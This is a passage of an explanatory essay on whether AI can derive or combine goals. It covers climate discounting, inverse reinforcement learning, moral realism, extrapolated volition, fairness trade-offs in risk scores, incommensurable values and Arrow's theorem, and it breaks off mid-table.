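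According to First Things' *Ought and Is*, Hume was attacking philosophers who thought that reason alone could establish right and wrong, and he went on to base obligation on moral feelings. He did not conclude that goals are arbitrary. A computer can study what people feel, but by Hume's argument, facts about those feelings don't by themselves establish what people ought to do.

### What a computer can work out

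A computer can look for the best means once someone supplies a final goal, as in the reservoir example. In *If You Want to Know What AI Does*, Warren Powell, who taught at Princeton for 39 years, writes of optimisation software that "we must choose the objective". He also claims that a neural network can only pursue the objective of matching its training data. This claim does not fit systems that developers train by rewarding them for completing tasks, but the developers still choose what to reward.

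Many political goals are means to other ends. A minister who wants lower interest rates, more police or a sea wall usually wants them for their effects, so good forecasts of what would happen with and without these measures could settle some of the arguments about them.

Forecasts can also count against a goal. If nobody is obliged to do the impossible, a forecast that a target is out of reach is a reason to drop it. But that principle is itself about what people ought to do, and getting as close as possible to an unreachable target may still be worthwhile.

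### Discounting climate damage

Climate economists have to compare the cost of cutting emissions now with damage that may come a century later. They do this by discounting. At an interest rate of 3%, £100 becomes £103 after a year, so £103 next year is worth £100 today. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019), which uses this example, calls the discount rate one of the most important choices in the economics of climate change. A standard formula for it is

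r = δ + ηg,

where r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of consumption, which is a forecast. The other two numbers express values. The first, δ, is how much less a person's well-being counts for each year further into the future. The second, η, is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by η%.

*Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, by Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues, shows how strong these effects are. If δ is 1.5%, the well-being of someone living in 100 years counts 77% less than that of someone alive today. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be about seven times richer by then. An extra dollar will then be worth about a seventh as much as today if η is 1, and about a fiftieth as much if η is 2.

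Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006, set δ at 0.1% and η at 1. William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, used 1.5% and 2 when he criticised Stern's review. The table assumes growth of 2% in every case. (Stern's own growth forecast was lower, so his rate was 1.4%.)

| Whose values | δ | η | Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years |
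|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $125 billion |
| Median of 173 experts | 0.5% | 1 | 2.5% | $85 billion |
| Nordhaus, later model | 1.5% | 1.45 | 4.4% | $13 billion |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

If preventing the damage cost $50 billion today, it would be worth paying for under Stern's values but not under Nordhaus's, even though both calculations use the same forecasts of damage and growth.

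Stern argues for a low δ because a person's date of birth doesn't make their well-being less important. His 0.1% allows only for a forecast risk that humanity will die out, which at that rate is about 10% over a century.

Nordhaus thought the discount rate should be consistent with the interest and savings rates seen in real markets. At a 5.5% annual return, $4.7 billion invested today would grow to $1 trillion in a century, enough to compensate people for the damage. Investing the full $50 billion would produce more than $10 trillion, so spending it on preventing the damage instead would leave future people worse off.

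Looking up a market rate doesn't remove the need for a value judgment. Future people will get the $10 trillion only if someone invests the money and nobody spends it for a hundred years. Market rates also reflect the choices of people alive now, since those born in 2100 can't yet save or borrow. Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, complains that many discussions of discounting overlook problems with the information that markets provide. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, concludes that people have to derive the right rate from economic forecasts and a view of what a fair distribution would be, so it is neither a basic ethical principle nor something they can observe in a market.

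Markets don't offer a single rate, either. Safe government bonds usually pay much less than shares. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's very low rate, but thought that economists were much less sure which interest rate to use than they seemed. This uncertainty makes distant damage matter more. If 2.1% and 5.5% were equally likely to be the true return on investment, the trillion dollars of damage would be worth the average of $125 billion and $4.7 billion, or about $65 billion. That is equivalent to using a rate of 2.8%, well below the midpoint of 3.8%. Averaging makes sense here because the uncertainty is about a fact, whereas averaging Stern's and Nordhaus's ethical views would be a further ethical choice.

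Nordhaus's argument rests on a fairly weak value judgment, that if two ways of helping future people cost the same, we should choose the one that helps them more. Few people would reject that. Much of the dispute about market rates is therefore about facts, such as whether anyone will make the investment and whether money could make up for the damage.

The dispute about δ is harder to settle with facts. Beckerman and Hepburn, in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, say that Stern ignored a respectable tradition, going back to Hume, which holds that people are entitled to care more about those close to them. On that view δ would be above zero, and they think most of the public would probably agree with it. A survey could test whether the public agrees, but it couldn't show whether δ should be above zero.

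Forecasts can still narrow such a disagreement. Stern (2008), in *The Economics of Climate Change*, says that risk on a global scale is at the core of the problem. If climate change made consumption fall by 1% a year, Stern's values would give a discount rate of −0.9% and Nordhaus's 2007 values −0.5%. The trillion dollars of damage would then be worth about $2.5 trillion or $1.7 trillion today, and both men would want to pay far more than $50 billion to prevent it.

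Hänsel and colleagues found something similar when they updated Nordhaus's model. He had concluded that the best policy would let the world warm by 3.5°C by 2100. With his values unchanged, better climate science lowered this to just under 3°C, and newer estimates of economic damage then lowered it to 2.2°C. Replacing his values with those of the 173 experts lowered it only to 2.0°C or 1.7°C, depending on how the experts' views were combined. After some further updates, about three-quarters of the experts' views led to a policy consistent with the 2°C target.

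Better facts therefore changed the recommendation more than different values did. The comparison depends partly on the order of the changes, since the experts' values, if applied first, would have lowered the original 3.5°C by 0.5°C or 1.1°C. Damage estimates can also include value judgments, such as what monetary value to assign to a death. Still, the comparison is good evidence that people can overestimate how much of a disagreement is about values.

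### Learning goals from behaviour

A computer might learn goals from what people do, an approach AI researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. They give a program people's actions and have it search for a reward function, a kind of objective function, that explains them. This reverses the usual method, which starts with a reward function and searches for the best actions. Most versions assume that people choose the best actions for their goals, apart from random errors. But many human errors are systematic, such as regularly underestimating how long a job will take.

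Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without assumptions about people's errors, behaviour reveals nothing about their goals. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour π, where

p(R) = π.

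Predicting a person's behaviour perfectly is not enough to determine what they want. Suppose a computer can predict perfectly that a man will buy cigarettes every morning. He may value the pleasure more than his health and be acting rationally, or he may value his health more but be unable to resist. He might even hate cigarettes and always do the opposite of what he wants. All three explanations predict the same purchases. Any reward function (a description of what he wants) can fit his behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner (a description of how his wants lead to actions). For example, a planner that produces the same actions regardless of what he wants is compatible with every reward function.

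More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the computer knows what he would do in every situation. Asking him would not be enough either, since his answer is more behaviour that needs interpreting. Any policy the computer followed on his behalf could also be very bad for him, because for at least one possible reward function it would lose at least half as much as the worst possible mistake.

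Scientists often choose between explanations by picking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe it. By this measure, some absurd explanations were about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the man wants nothing and just behaves as he does. In another, he wants exactly what he does at every moment. Describing a reversed version of the true explanation, in which he wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, takes only a few more instructions than describing the true one. An AI system that chose the reversed version would work against everything he wanted.

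They also conjecture that a reasonable explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, seeing the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation was a single character.

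Armstrong and Mindermann proved only that the man's behaviour doesn't reveal what he wants. They call this an instance of Hume's problem, but it is a separate problem, because what he wants is a fact about him. Knowing what he wants would not by itself show that anyone should help him get it.

Yet people work out what others want all the time, as Armstrong and Mindermann accept. Since people often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A computer could also use such assumptions, for example that people make fewer mistakes in simple, familiar choices, or that regret is usually a sign of a mistake. Either would help to rule out the explanation that a man always does the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions like these will be enough for a computer to infer the rest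 from data, but nobody has proved this.

This reply is probably good enough for many practical purposes. A language model trained on what people write about each other should pick up many of the assumptions they share, but people also differ in some of their assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and an experiment in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and some later changed their minds. Brain scans could add evidence that behaviour alone can't provide, but somebody would still have to decide which process in the smoker's brain counts as what he really wants.

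### If there are moral facts

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards this view and 26% rejected it or leaned against it. If the realists are right, a machine that reasons better than people might discover what they should aim for, just as it might discover a new theorem.

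Realists point out that people argue about morality as if there were correct answers. Most people now think that slavery was wrong even in societies that approved of it, so they can't think that right and wrong depend only on what a society approves of. Instruments can't detect right and wrong, but they can't detect numbers either, and few people doubt that mathematics contains truths. These arguments aren't decisive, because someone who thinks morality comes from feelings can also condemn slavery everywhere, and mathematicians agree with each other much more than moral philosophers do.

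If moral realism is true, Hume's point about deduction still holds but could matter less. A description of molecules that never uses the word "water" doesn't logically imply anything about water, yet chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Some realists think goodness might similarly be a natural property, perhaps whatever makes people flourish. Scientists accept many theories that their evidence supports but doesn't logically imply, so facts might support a goal in the same way.

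A goal that an AI system derived from facts and forecasts would be hard to check. People can test the theory that water is H₂O by passing an electric current through water, which produces twice as much hydrogen as oxygen by volume. It would be harder to test an AI system's conclusion that governments should spend half their budgets on reducing the suffering of wild animals. The system might be right, or it might have made a mistake that nobody could find. People could check its facts and logic, and compare its conclusion with the moral judgments they feel surest of. But that comparison would count against any discovery that overturned those judgments, and those would be the most useful discoveries the system could make.

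Developers could train a model only on texts written before 1750 and see whether it condemned slavery, much as they test forecasters on past events. Success would show that the model can anticipate modern moral opinion, which is good evidence of moral insight only if modern opinion is right. Agreement between several AI systems would also be weak evidence, because developers train them on similar human writing. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection shaped human moral attitudes to help people survive and reproduce, so it would be a coincidence if those attitudes matched independent moral facts. Moral realists reply that careful reasoning can correct a bad starting point, as it has in physics. That may be true, but physicists could also test their theories by experiment.

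### Asking what people would want

A machine could also help choose goals without anyone assuming that there are moral facts. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should pursue what humanity as a whole would want, "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we would like to be. It would act only on wishes that cohered across humanity. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives as an advantage that the programmers don't have to choose a moral theory and write it into the machine.

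The machine would act more cautiously when its predictions were less reliable. It would consider how uncertain the predicted wish was, whether the wish contradicted itself, and how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would ask a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

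This proposal turns much of the problem of setting goals into a forecast of what Fred would want if he knew more. But someone still has to decide that these wishes are the ones that count, and choose how to predict them. Suppose Fred would become a vegetarian if he learned about farming before economics, but not if he learned about them in the other order. He might keep either view after learning both subjects, so choosing one order would need a justification. Yudkowsky wanted people's wishes to determine the method too, but the machine would already need a method to discover those wishes. No one could check the prediction either, because the better-informed Fred would never exist.

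LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal. It would be extremely difficult to implement, and people's values might not converge. If they didn't, the machine would leave options open, but it would then give little help with the questions people disagree about most. Combining different people's wishes also raises problems. Yudkowsky said the text was out of date within two days, though he still thought it was roughly right.

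Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People in every past age held moral beliefs that now look terrible, and some of today's beliefs will probably look just as bad. Writing those beliefs into a very powerful system might make them permanent, so he suggests that designers specify a way of finding the goal instead. He considers telling the machine to do whatever is morally right, and to follow people's extrapolated wishes if it finds no moral facts. He notes that this could go badly for people if doing what is right required them to make great sacrifices. A milder version would tell the machine to do what people would want, as long as it is morally permissible.

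The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which people do more of the thinking themselves. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then debate what to aim for, perhaps for centuries, before doing anything irreversible.

Waiting could be worthwhile before an irreversible choice. Suppose humanity must choose once between two futures, one worth 1 and the other 0.5. If people have a 60% chance of choosing the better future today, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If a century of debate raised that chance to 80%, the expected value would be 0.9. Waiting would then be worth it unless the delay reduced the future's value by more than about 11%.

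The calculation assumes that debate improves people's judgment, but a century of debate might instead let the most powerful groups shape everyone's opinions. The economist Robin Hanson objects that somebody would have to prevent irreversible changes in the meantime, which would probably take a world government with enormous power. Setting up such a government might also be irreversible. Some decisions can't wait, because carbon dioxide emitted during the debate will stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

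The long reflection also starts from a value judgment that people should keep their options open while they are unsure. People with very different final goals could accept this, so it is a much less controversial starting point than a particular moral theory.

### Values inside forecasts

The premise that forecasts are purely factual is also open to doubt. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he said people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

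Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Storm warnings show how this would work. Let C be the cost of protecting against a storm, L the loss that protection would prevent, and p the probability of the storm. Without protection, the expected avoidable loss is pL, so it is worth acting when pL is greater than C, or

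p > C/L.

Suppose a harbour café can bring in its furniture for £100 and prevent £400 of damage if the storm comes. It should act when the probability of the storm is above 25%. A factory that would lose £60,000 by closing for the day, but prevent a £100,000 loss if the storm comes, should act above 60%. A hospital that can move its patients upstairs for £20,000 and avoid a loss of £1 million should act above 2%.

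If the forecast is 10%, the hospital should act and the other two should not. A forecaster who issued only a yes-or-no warning would have to choose one threshold for everybody, which is a value judgment made on their behalf. Publishing the probability lets each of them choose their own threshold. The hospital, rather than the forecaster, then makes the hard trade-off between money and its patients' safety.

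Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a 10% chance of a storm has accepted the hypothesis that the chance is 10%, and must have decided that the evidence for this was good enough. This answer is weaker than his original argument, because a forecaster can report the probability with the same care whatever the users stand to lose. But the stakes can still reasonably affect how long the forecaster looks for evidence. An AI system that searches for news has to stop at some point, and it is worth searching longer before forecasting a war than before forecasting a football result.

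Values also affect a model before anyone asks it for a probability. Weather models that minimise squared error rarely forecast record heat, so developers who chose that score treated a missed heatwave as less serious than a false alarm, whether or not they meant to.

Even when forecasters publish probabilities, someone still has to choose what to forecast. A government that asks only how a flood barrier would affect total property losses will learn little about tenants who own almost nothing. It could ask for a separate forecast of how many people would lose their homes, but someone first has to think that this matters.

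## Can trade-offs be computed when values conflict?

A computer can work out which options are worth considering and, for each, how much of one good must be given up to gain more of another. It can't choose among them until someone supplies a rule for weighing the goods, and sensible rules often lead to different choices. Some philosophers argue that for certain choices no rule is the correct one, in which case people couldn't find the correct answer either.

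### The Pareto front

Countries that transplant livers need a rule for how far a donated organ may travel. Sharing livers widely helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but a long journey can damage the organ. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and his colleagues used American transplant records to simulate hundreds of such rules. For each rule, they recorded how many people died, how unequal access was between regions, and how far the livers travelled.

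A program can then discard every rule that some other rule beats on one measure without losing on any other. The remaining rules form the Pareto front, where improving one measure always makes another worse. A small version with invented numbers shows how this helps:

| Rule | Deaths per year | Gap in access between regions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 12 points |
| B | 1,010 | 6 points |
| C | 1,030 | 8 points |
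| D | 1,060 | 5 points |

The program discards rule C because rule B results in fewer deaths and a smaller gap. Going from A to B halves the gap and adds ten deaths a year, whereas going from B to D narrows it by only one more point and adds fifty. People who disagree about A and B may well agree that D's smaller gap doesn't justify the extra deaths. But the figures don't determine whether halving the gap justifies ten more deaths a year, and Bertsimas's team left that kind of decision to policymakers.

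The front becomes less useful as the number of goals grows, because one option rarely beats another on all of them. If scores on different goals are unrelated, about 5 of 100 options remain on the front with two goals, and about 44 remain with five.

Spizzirri (2026) objects in *The Specification Trap* that a Pareto front only postpones the weighing. A system that has to act still needs to pick one option, by using hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person each time. Asking a person is practical for a national liver allocation policy, which rarely changes, but not for a program that moderates millions of posts a day.

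### Choosing the weights and the formula

A self-driving car has to make trade-offs too quickly for a person to be consulted. Its software usually combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into a single weighted score and takes the path that scores best. Engineers set the weights by trying them out in test scenarios, and Wang notes that nobody claims they represent a defensible ethical judgment. The weights still affect how much risk the car imposes on pedestrians in ordinary driving.

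The formula matters as well as the weights. Suppose a health service can afford one clinic for two villages. A clinic in either village would save ten lives there and none in the other, while a clinic halfway between them would save four in each. Neither alternative saves more lives in both villages than the halfway clinic, so the halfway clinic is on the Pareto front.

A weighted sum gives one village a weight w between 0 and 1 and the other a weight of 1 − w. The scores are then

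10w, 10(1 − w) and 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4.

Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so one of the village clinics always scores at least 5, and the halfway clinic never wins. An official who saw only the winner for each w would not learn that the halfway clinic was an option.

Other formulas do select the halfway clinic, such as maximising the smaller of the two numbers or multiplying them. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible will reject it, because it saves eight instead of ten, but someone who thinks neither village should be abandoned may prefer it. Choosing whether to add or multiply is therefore a value judgment, although it looks like a technical detail. Facts still matter, because if a mobile clinic could serve the villages in alternate years, each would average five lives saved a year, and the halfway clinic would be worse for both.

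### Two kinds of fairness

A new option can sometimes remove a trade-off, as the mobile clinic does, but some conflicts are mathematically unavoidable. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely American defendants are to reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that the rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend.

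Both sides had their figures right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Her equation connects four quantities. The base rate p is the share of a group who reoffend, and precision is the share of flagged people who do. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders the program fails to flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of everyone else that it flags:

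false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

If precision and the miss rate are the same in two groups but their base rates differ, their false-positive rates must differ too. Suppose precision is 0.8, the miss rate is 0.2, and each group has 1,000 people. Where the base rate is 50%, 500 people will reoffend and the program flags 400 of them. For its precision to be 0.8, it must also flag 100 of the 500 people who won't reoffend, or 20%. Where the base rate is 20%, it flags 160 of the 200 people who will reoffend and 40 of the 800 who won't, or 5%. Someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

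A designer can make any two of the three measures equal, but the third will then differ:

| Equal in both groups | Base rate | Flagged people who reoffend | Reoffenders missed | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 50% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| | 20% | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Miss rate and false-positive rate | 50% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| | 20% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Precision and false-positive rate | 50% | 80% | 80% | 5% |
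| | 20% | 80% | 20% | 5% |

In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, the recidivism rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so COMPAS could not have met both sides' definitions of fairness.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities. They asked for scores that were calibrated within each group. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score, x, in both groups, and everyone else to have the same average score, y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

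px + (1 − p)y = p, or y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).

If p differs between the groups while x and y do not, this can hold only when x is 1 and y is 0, which means the predictions are perfect. Unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, any way of scoring people will be unfair by at least one of these standards. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this is also true when people assign the scores.

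Better forecasts would reduce the conflict. With a precision of 0.98 and a miss rate of 0.02, the false-positive rates in the example would be 2% and 0.5%. But predictions about individual lives are far less accurate than that, as the Fragile Families results showed. The base rates are also open to dispute. Researchers often count new arrests as reoffending, so if the police watch one group more closely, the recorded difference between groups will exaggerate the real one.

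Even within a single group, somebody has to decide how much worse it is to miss a reoffender than to flag someone wrongly. Chouldechova cites estimates from 2.6 times as bad to more than 15 times. By the same reasoning as for storm warnings, a court should flag anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 28% if it accepts 2.6, or above about 6% if it accepts 15.

### Options that no scale can rank

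A judge could accept all this mathematics and still be sure which kind of fairness matters more. The trade-offs argument also depends on the claim that no weighting is correct. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, its best-known defender, thought that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure, so any choice between them means losing something important.

Philosophers use "incommensurable" for what Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls a "jumble of loosely related ideas". In the sense most relevant here, two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Options can serve different values without being incommensurable. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. Both options are on the Pareto front because neither is better on every value, but preventing the Holocaust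 is clearly better overall.

The standard argument that such options exist is called the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with an example from Joseph Raz. A woman could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two careers were equal, a small improvement to the legal career, such as slightly higher pay, would make it better than the musical one. But the extra pay doesn't seem to make it better, so the careers were not equal.

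Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that such careers can still be compared. She says they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her main argument, she compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang thinks that one small step along the series can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

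Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument for parity relies on the vagueness of "comparable", much as the heap paradox relies on the vagueness of "heap". Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. The objection weakens the case for parity, but not the small-improvement argument.

Raz also thought that some relationships depend on refusing to make certain comparisons. Many people would be indignant at an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought that someone who would put a price on that companionship isn't capable of it, not that it was worth more than any sum. Chang replies that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions. If Raz is right, though, a program that asked people to price everything they cared about could damage some of it.

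### Should a machine stop and ask?

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that machines that make choices for people should be able to recognise hard choices, meaning choices between options that are on a par. She argues that when a machine detects a hard choice, it should stop and wait for human input. In her view, a coin toss would be acceptable if the options were incomparable or the machine was merely uncertain, but not if the options are on a par.

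Ruth Chang thinks people settle hard choices by committing to an option. For example, a woman who commits to being a philosopher gives herself a new reason to be one. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she compares AI systems that decide for people to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career. The career may be good, but the child has not made it their own. She thinks fixing this requires a fundamental and expensive change in how developers build AI.

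Wang agrees that current systems can't identify hard choices. A weighted sum always ranks the options or scores them as equal, so it can't show that no ranking exists. A Pareto front doesn't help, because it treats the pairing of the Holocaust and the cake the same way as a pairing of two careers. A machine also can't easily learn the difference from people's choices, because someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it only after long thought.

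But Wang finds Chang's proposal too general. A car that handed control to its passenger at every hard choice would be dangerous, and stopping to ask would defeat the purpose of high-speed trading software. People have let ordinary computer programs make decisions for decades without expecting them to find any choice hard. Wang also sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona. These are good reasons to reject a universal rule, but they don't count against using Chang's proposal for slow, important decisions such as a liver policy.

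Language models pose a problem for both of them, because a chatbot will readily say that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang replies that a chatbot advising on a holiday is playing the part of someone choosing, and that its training data rarely separates hard choices from ties or uncertainty. These objections may not matter to a user who only wants a warning that a choice is hard. Researchers could test whether a model's warnings are reliable by improving one option slightly and asking again.

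Wang proposes instead that a machine hold several reasonable sets of weights and act only when the same option is best under all of them. In the reservoir example, the operator should open the gates if a flooded town is more than five times as bad as a ruined harvest. Suppose reasonable people put the ratio anywhere from three to eight. Opening the gates is then right at the high ratios but not at the low ones, so the machine reports a hard choice.

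If the risk of a flood with the gates shut rose from 25% to 27%, the threshold would fall from 5 to about 4.5. Different sets of weights would still lead to different choices, as the small-improvement argument would lead us to expect. If the risk were 40%, the threshold would fall below 3, and opening the gates would be the better choice under every set of weights. A better forecast can therefore make the choice clear even when nobody knows the exact weights.

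Someone still has to choose the limits of three and eight, though people may find it easier to agree on a range than on a single number. The machine will constantly request help if the range is too wide and miss hard choices if it is too narrow. Wang proposes the design but has not tested it.

### Is one option really better after all?

Some philosophers think that every pair of options has a ranking, but that people can't always tell what it is. Suppose a legal career would be slightly better for someone than another career, but she can judge careers only to within 20 points out of 100. A pay rise worth one point wouldn't be enough for her to decide which to choose. She would behave as the small-improvement argument describes, even though one career was better.

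Defenders of incommensurability respond with the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. They say the choice would still be hard even if he knew exactly what each option would achieve. This shows that his difficulty isn't only about the consequences. But he might still not know how much each consequence matters, and it is hard to see what evidence could rule that out.

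Others, including the philosopher John Broome, think hard choices are a kind of vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs won't settle it. "Better" may be vague in the same way. Broome's best-known argument for this depends on a principle that several philosophers have disputed with published counterexamples. A simpler argument is that everyone already accepts that words are vague, so we don't need to add a new relation such as parity. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl go further, arguing that the logic of comparisons rules out any case in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good.

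A machine's role depends on which theory is right. If people simply don't know the right ranking, a wiser machine might discover it, although people might have no way to check its answer. If "better" is vague, a machine can adopt any ranking consistent with the word's meaning, but there is no further fact to discover. If the options are on a par, Chang would say that a person should decide.

People can choose between lives, money and liberty without ranking them. The fact that they make such choices all the time therefore doesn't prove that they can compare these values. Someone can reasonably take any option as long as no other is better, and the choice alone doesn't show whether she preferred it or just picked it.

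A government has a good reason to act as if there were a single exchange rate, because using different weights for the same trade-off is wasteful. Suppose its transport department spends £10 million to save one life while its hospitals turn down treatments that would save a life for £1 million. Moving £10 million from transport to hospitals would save nine more lives. However, consistency alone can't show whether a life is worth £1 million or £10 million, because the government could apply either figure everywhere.

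### The money pump

Gustafsson (2022) makes a similar argument about individuals in *Money-Pump Arguments*, which defends the standard rules for rational preferences. In his opening example, a professor prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps the professor is back with contract A and has lost $60.

One of the rules he defends is completeness, which requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose the woman in Raz's example has a good legal career and does not rank it against the musical career, even as equal. She switches to music. Later someone offers her a slightly worse legal career, which she also does not rank against music, and she switches again. She now has a worse version of what she started with, and might pay to get the original back. With complete preferences, she would have switched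 to music only if she thought it at least as good as her original legal career. She would then have preferred music to the worse legal career and refused the second switch.

The usual answer is that her preferences permitted those switches but didn't require them, whereas the professor's required every trade. She can avoid the loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. Philosophers have offered several reasons for sticking to a choice. Nien-hê Hsieh argues that someone who constantly changes careers misunderstands what makes a career worthwhile, and Chang argues that the woman's commitment to music gives her a new reason to stay. Broome thinks she may change her mind as long as she disowns her earlier decision.

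Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice, which means sticking to an earlier plan when one would otherwise choose differently. A critic of the woman's policy can fairly ask why a career she no longer has should affect which career is better for her now. The policy also relies on memory, which is easy to arrange for one program, but two departments sharing a budget could still make the losing trades between them.

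A person can follow this policy without having complete preferences beforehand. Once she has switched to music, she acts as if it were better than the worse legal career, but someone who began with a different set of offers could end up acting as if the reverse were true. A machine could likewise avoid being exploited without anyone giving it a single correct set of weights at the start.

### What is different about machines

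The fairness results apply to any judge, human or machine, and a minister who adds up lives can never choose the halfway clinic either. If no weighting of floods against harvests is correct, a person can't find a correct one either. The trade-offs argument alone is therefore no reason to think that people would choose better.

People can change their priorities by thinking about them. Sartre's student, for example, could come to care most about the war. Wang argues that no current AI system can change its objectives in this way, because even systems that adjust their objectives do so within a framework that people designed. Wang also doubts that developers should try to build one that can, because it might adopt dangerous goals.

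Commitment matters most in choices about a person's own life. An official's commitment to protecting the town doesn't give the farmers a reason to accept losing their harvest. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) extend Chang's idea to decisions that affect many people, and argue that weighing the options becomes political because those people differ in their interests and power.

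Another difference is that judges each resolve borderline cases slightly differently, whereas one program used nationwide resolves them all in the same way. The program therefore has the advantage of treating similar defendants alike. But if several weightings are reasonable, whoever sets the program's weights imposes one of them on every defendant in the country, and so has far more influence than any single judge.

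## Can AI combine many people's values into one goal, and by what right?

AI can combine many people's values into one goal, but somebody has to choose the rule for combining them, and reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same votes. This limit is mathematical, so it applies to parliaments as well as computers. In two experiments, AI systems still found compromises that people preferred to those of human referees and mediators. Whether an AI system would have the right to impose a goal is a separate question that depends heavily on who authorised it and whether they can withdraw that authority.

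### A majority that goes in circles

Anna, Ben and Carla sit on a town council that can afford only one of three projects: a flood wall, a school or a clinic. Anna ranks the wall first, the school second and the clinic third. Ben ranks the school first, the clinic second and the wall third. Carla ranks the clinic first, the wall second and the school third. Anna and Carla form a majority for the wall over the school, Anna and Ben for the school over the clinic, and Ben and Carla for the clinic over the wall. Majority voting therefore gives the council no consistent ranking, even though each councillor has one.

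Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the council votes first between the wall and the school, the wall wins and then loses to the clinic. The school or the wall would win instead if the council left it until last. An AI system that scheduled the votes would have the same power, even if it counted every vote correctly.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. He set four conditions:

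- The rule must work whatever rankings people have.
- It must produce a complete ranking with no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the combined ranking must put A above B.
- The combined ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of C.

With three or more options, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

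Most voting rules give up the last condition, and they can then disagree with each other. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
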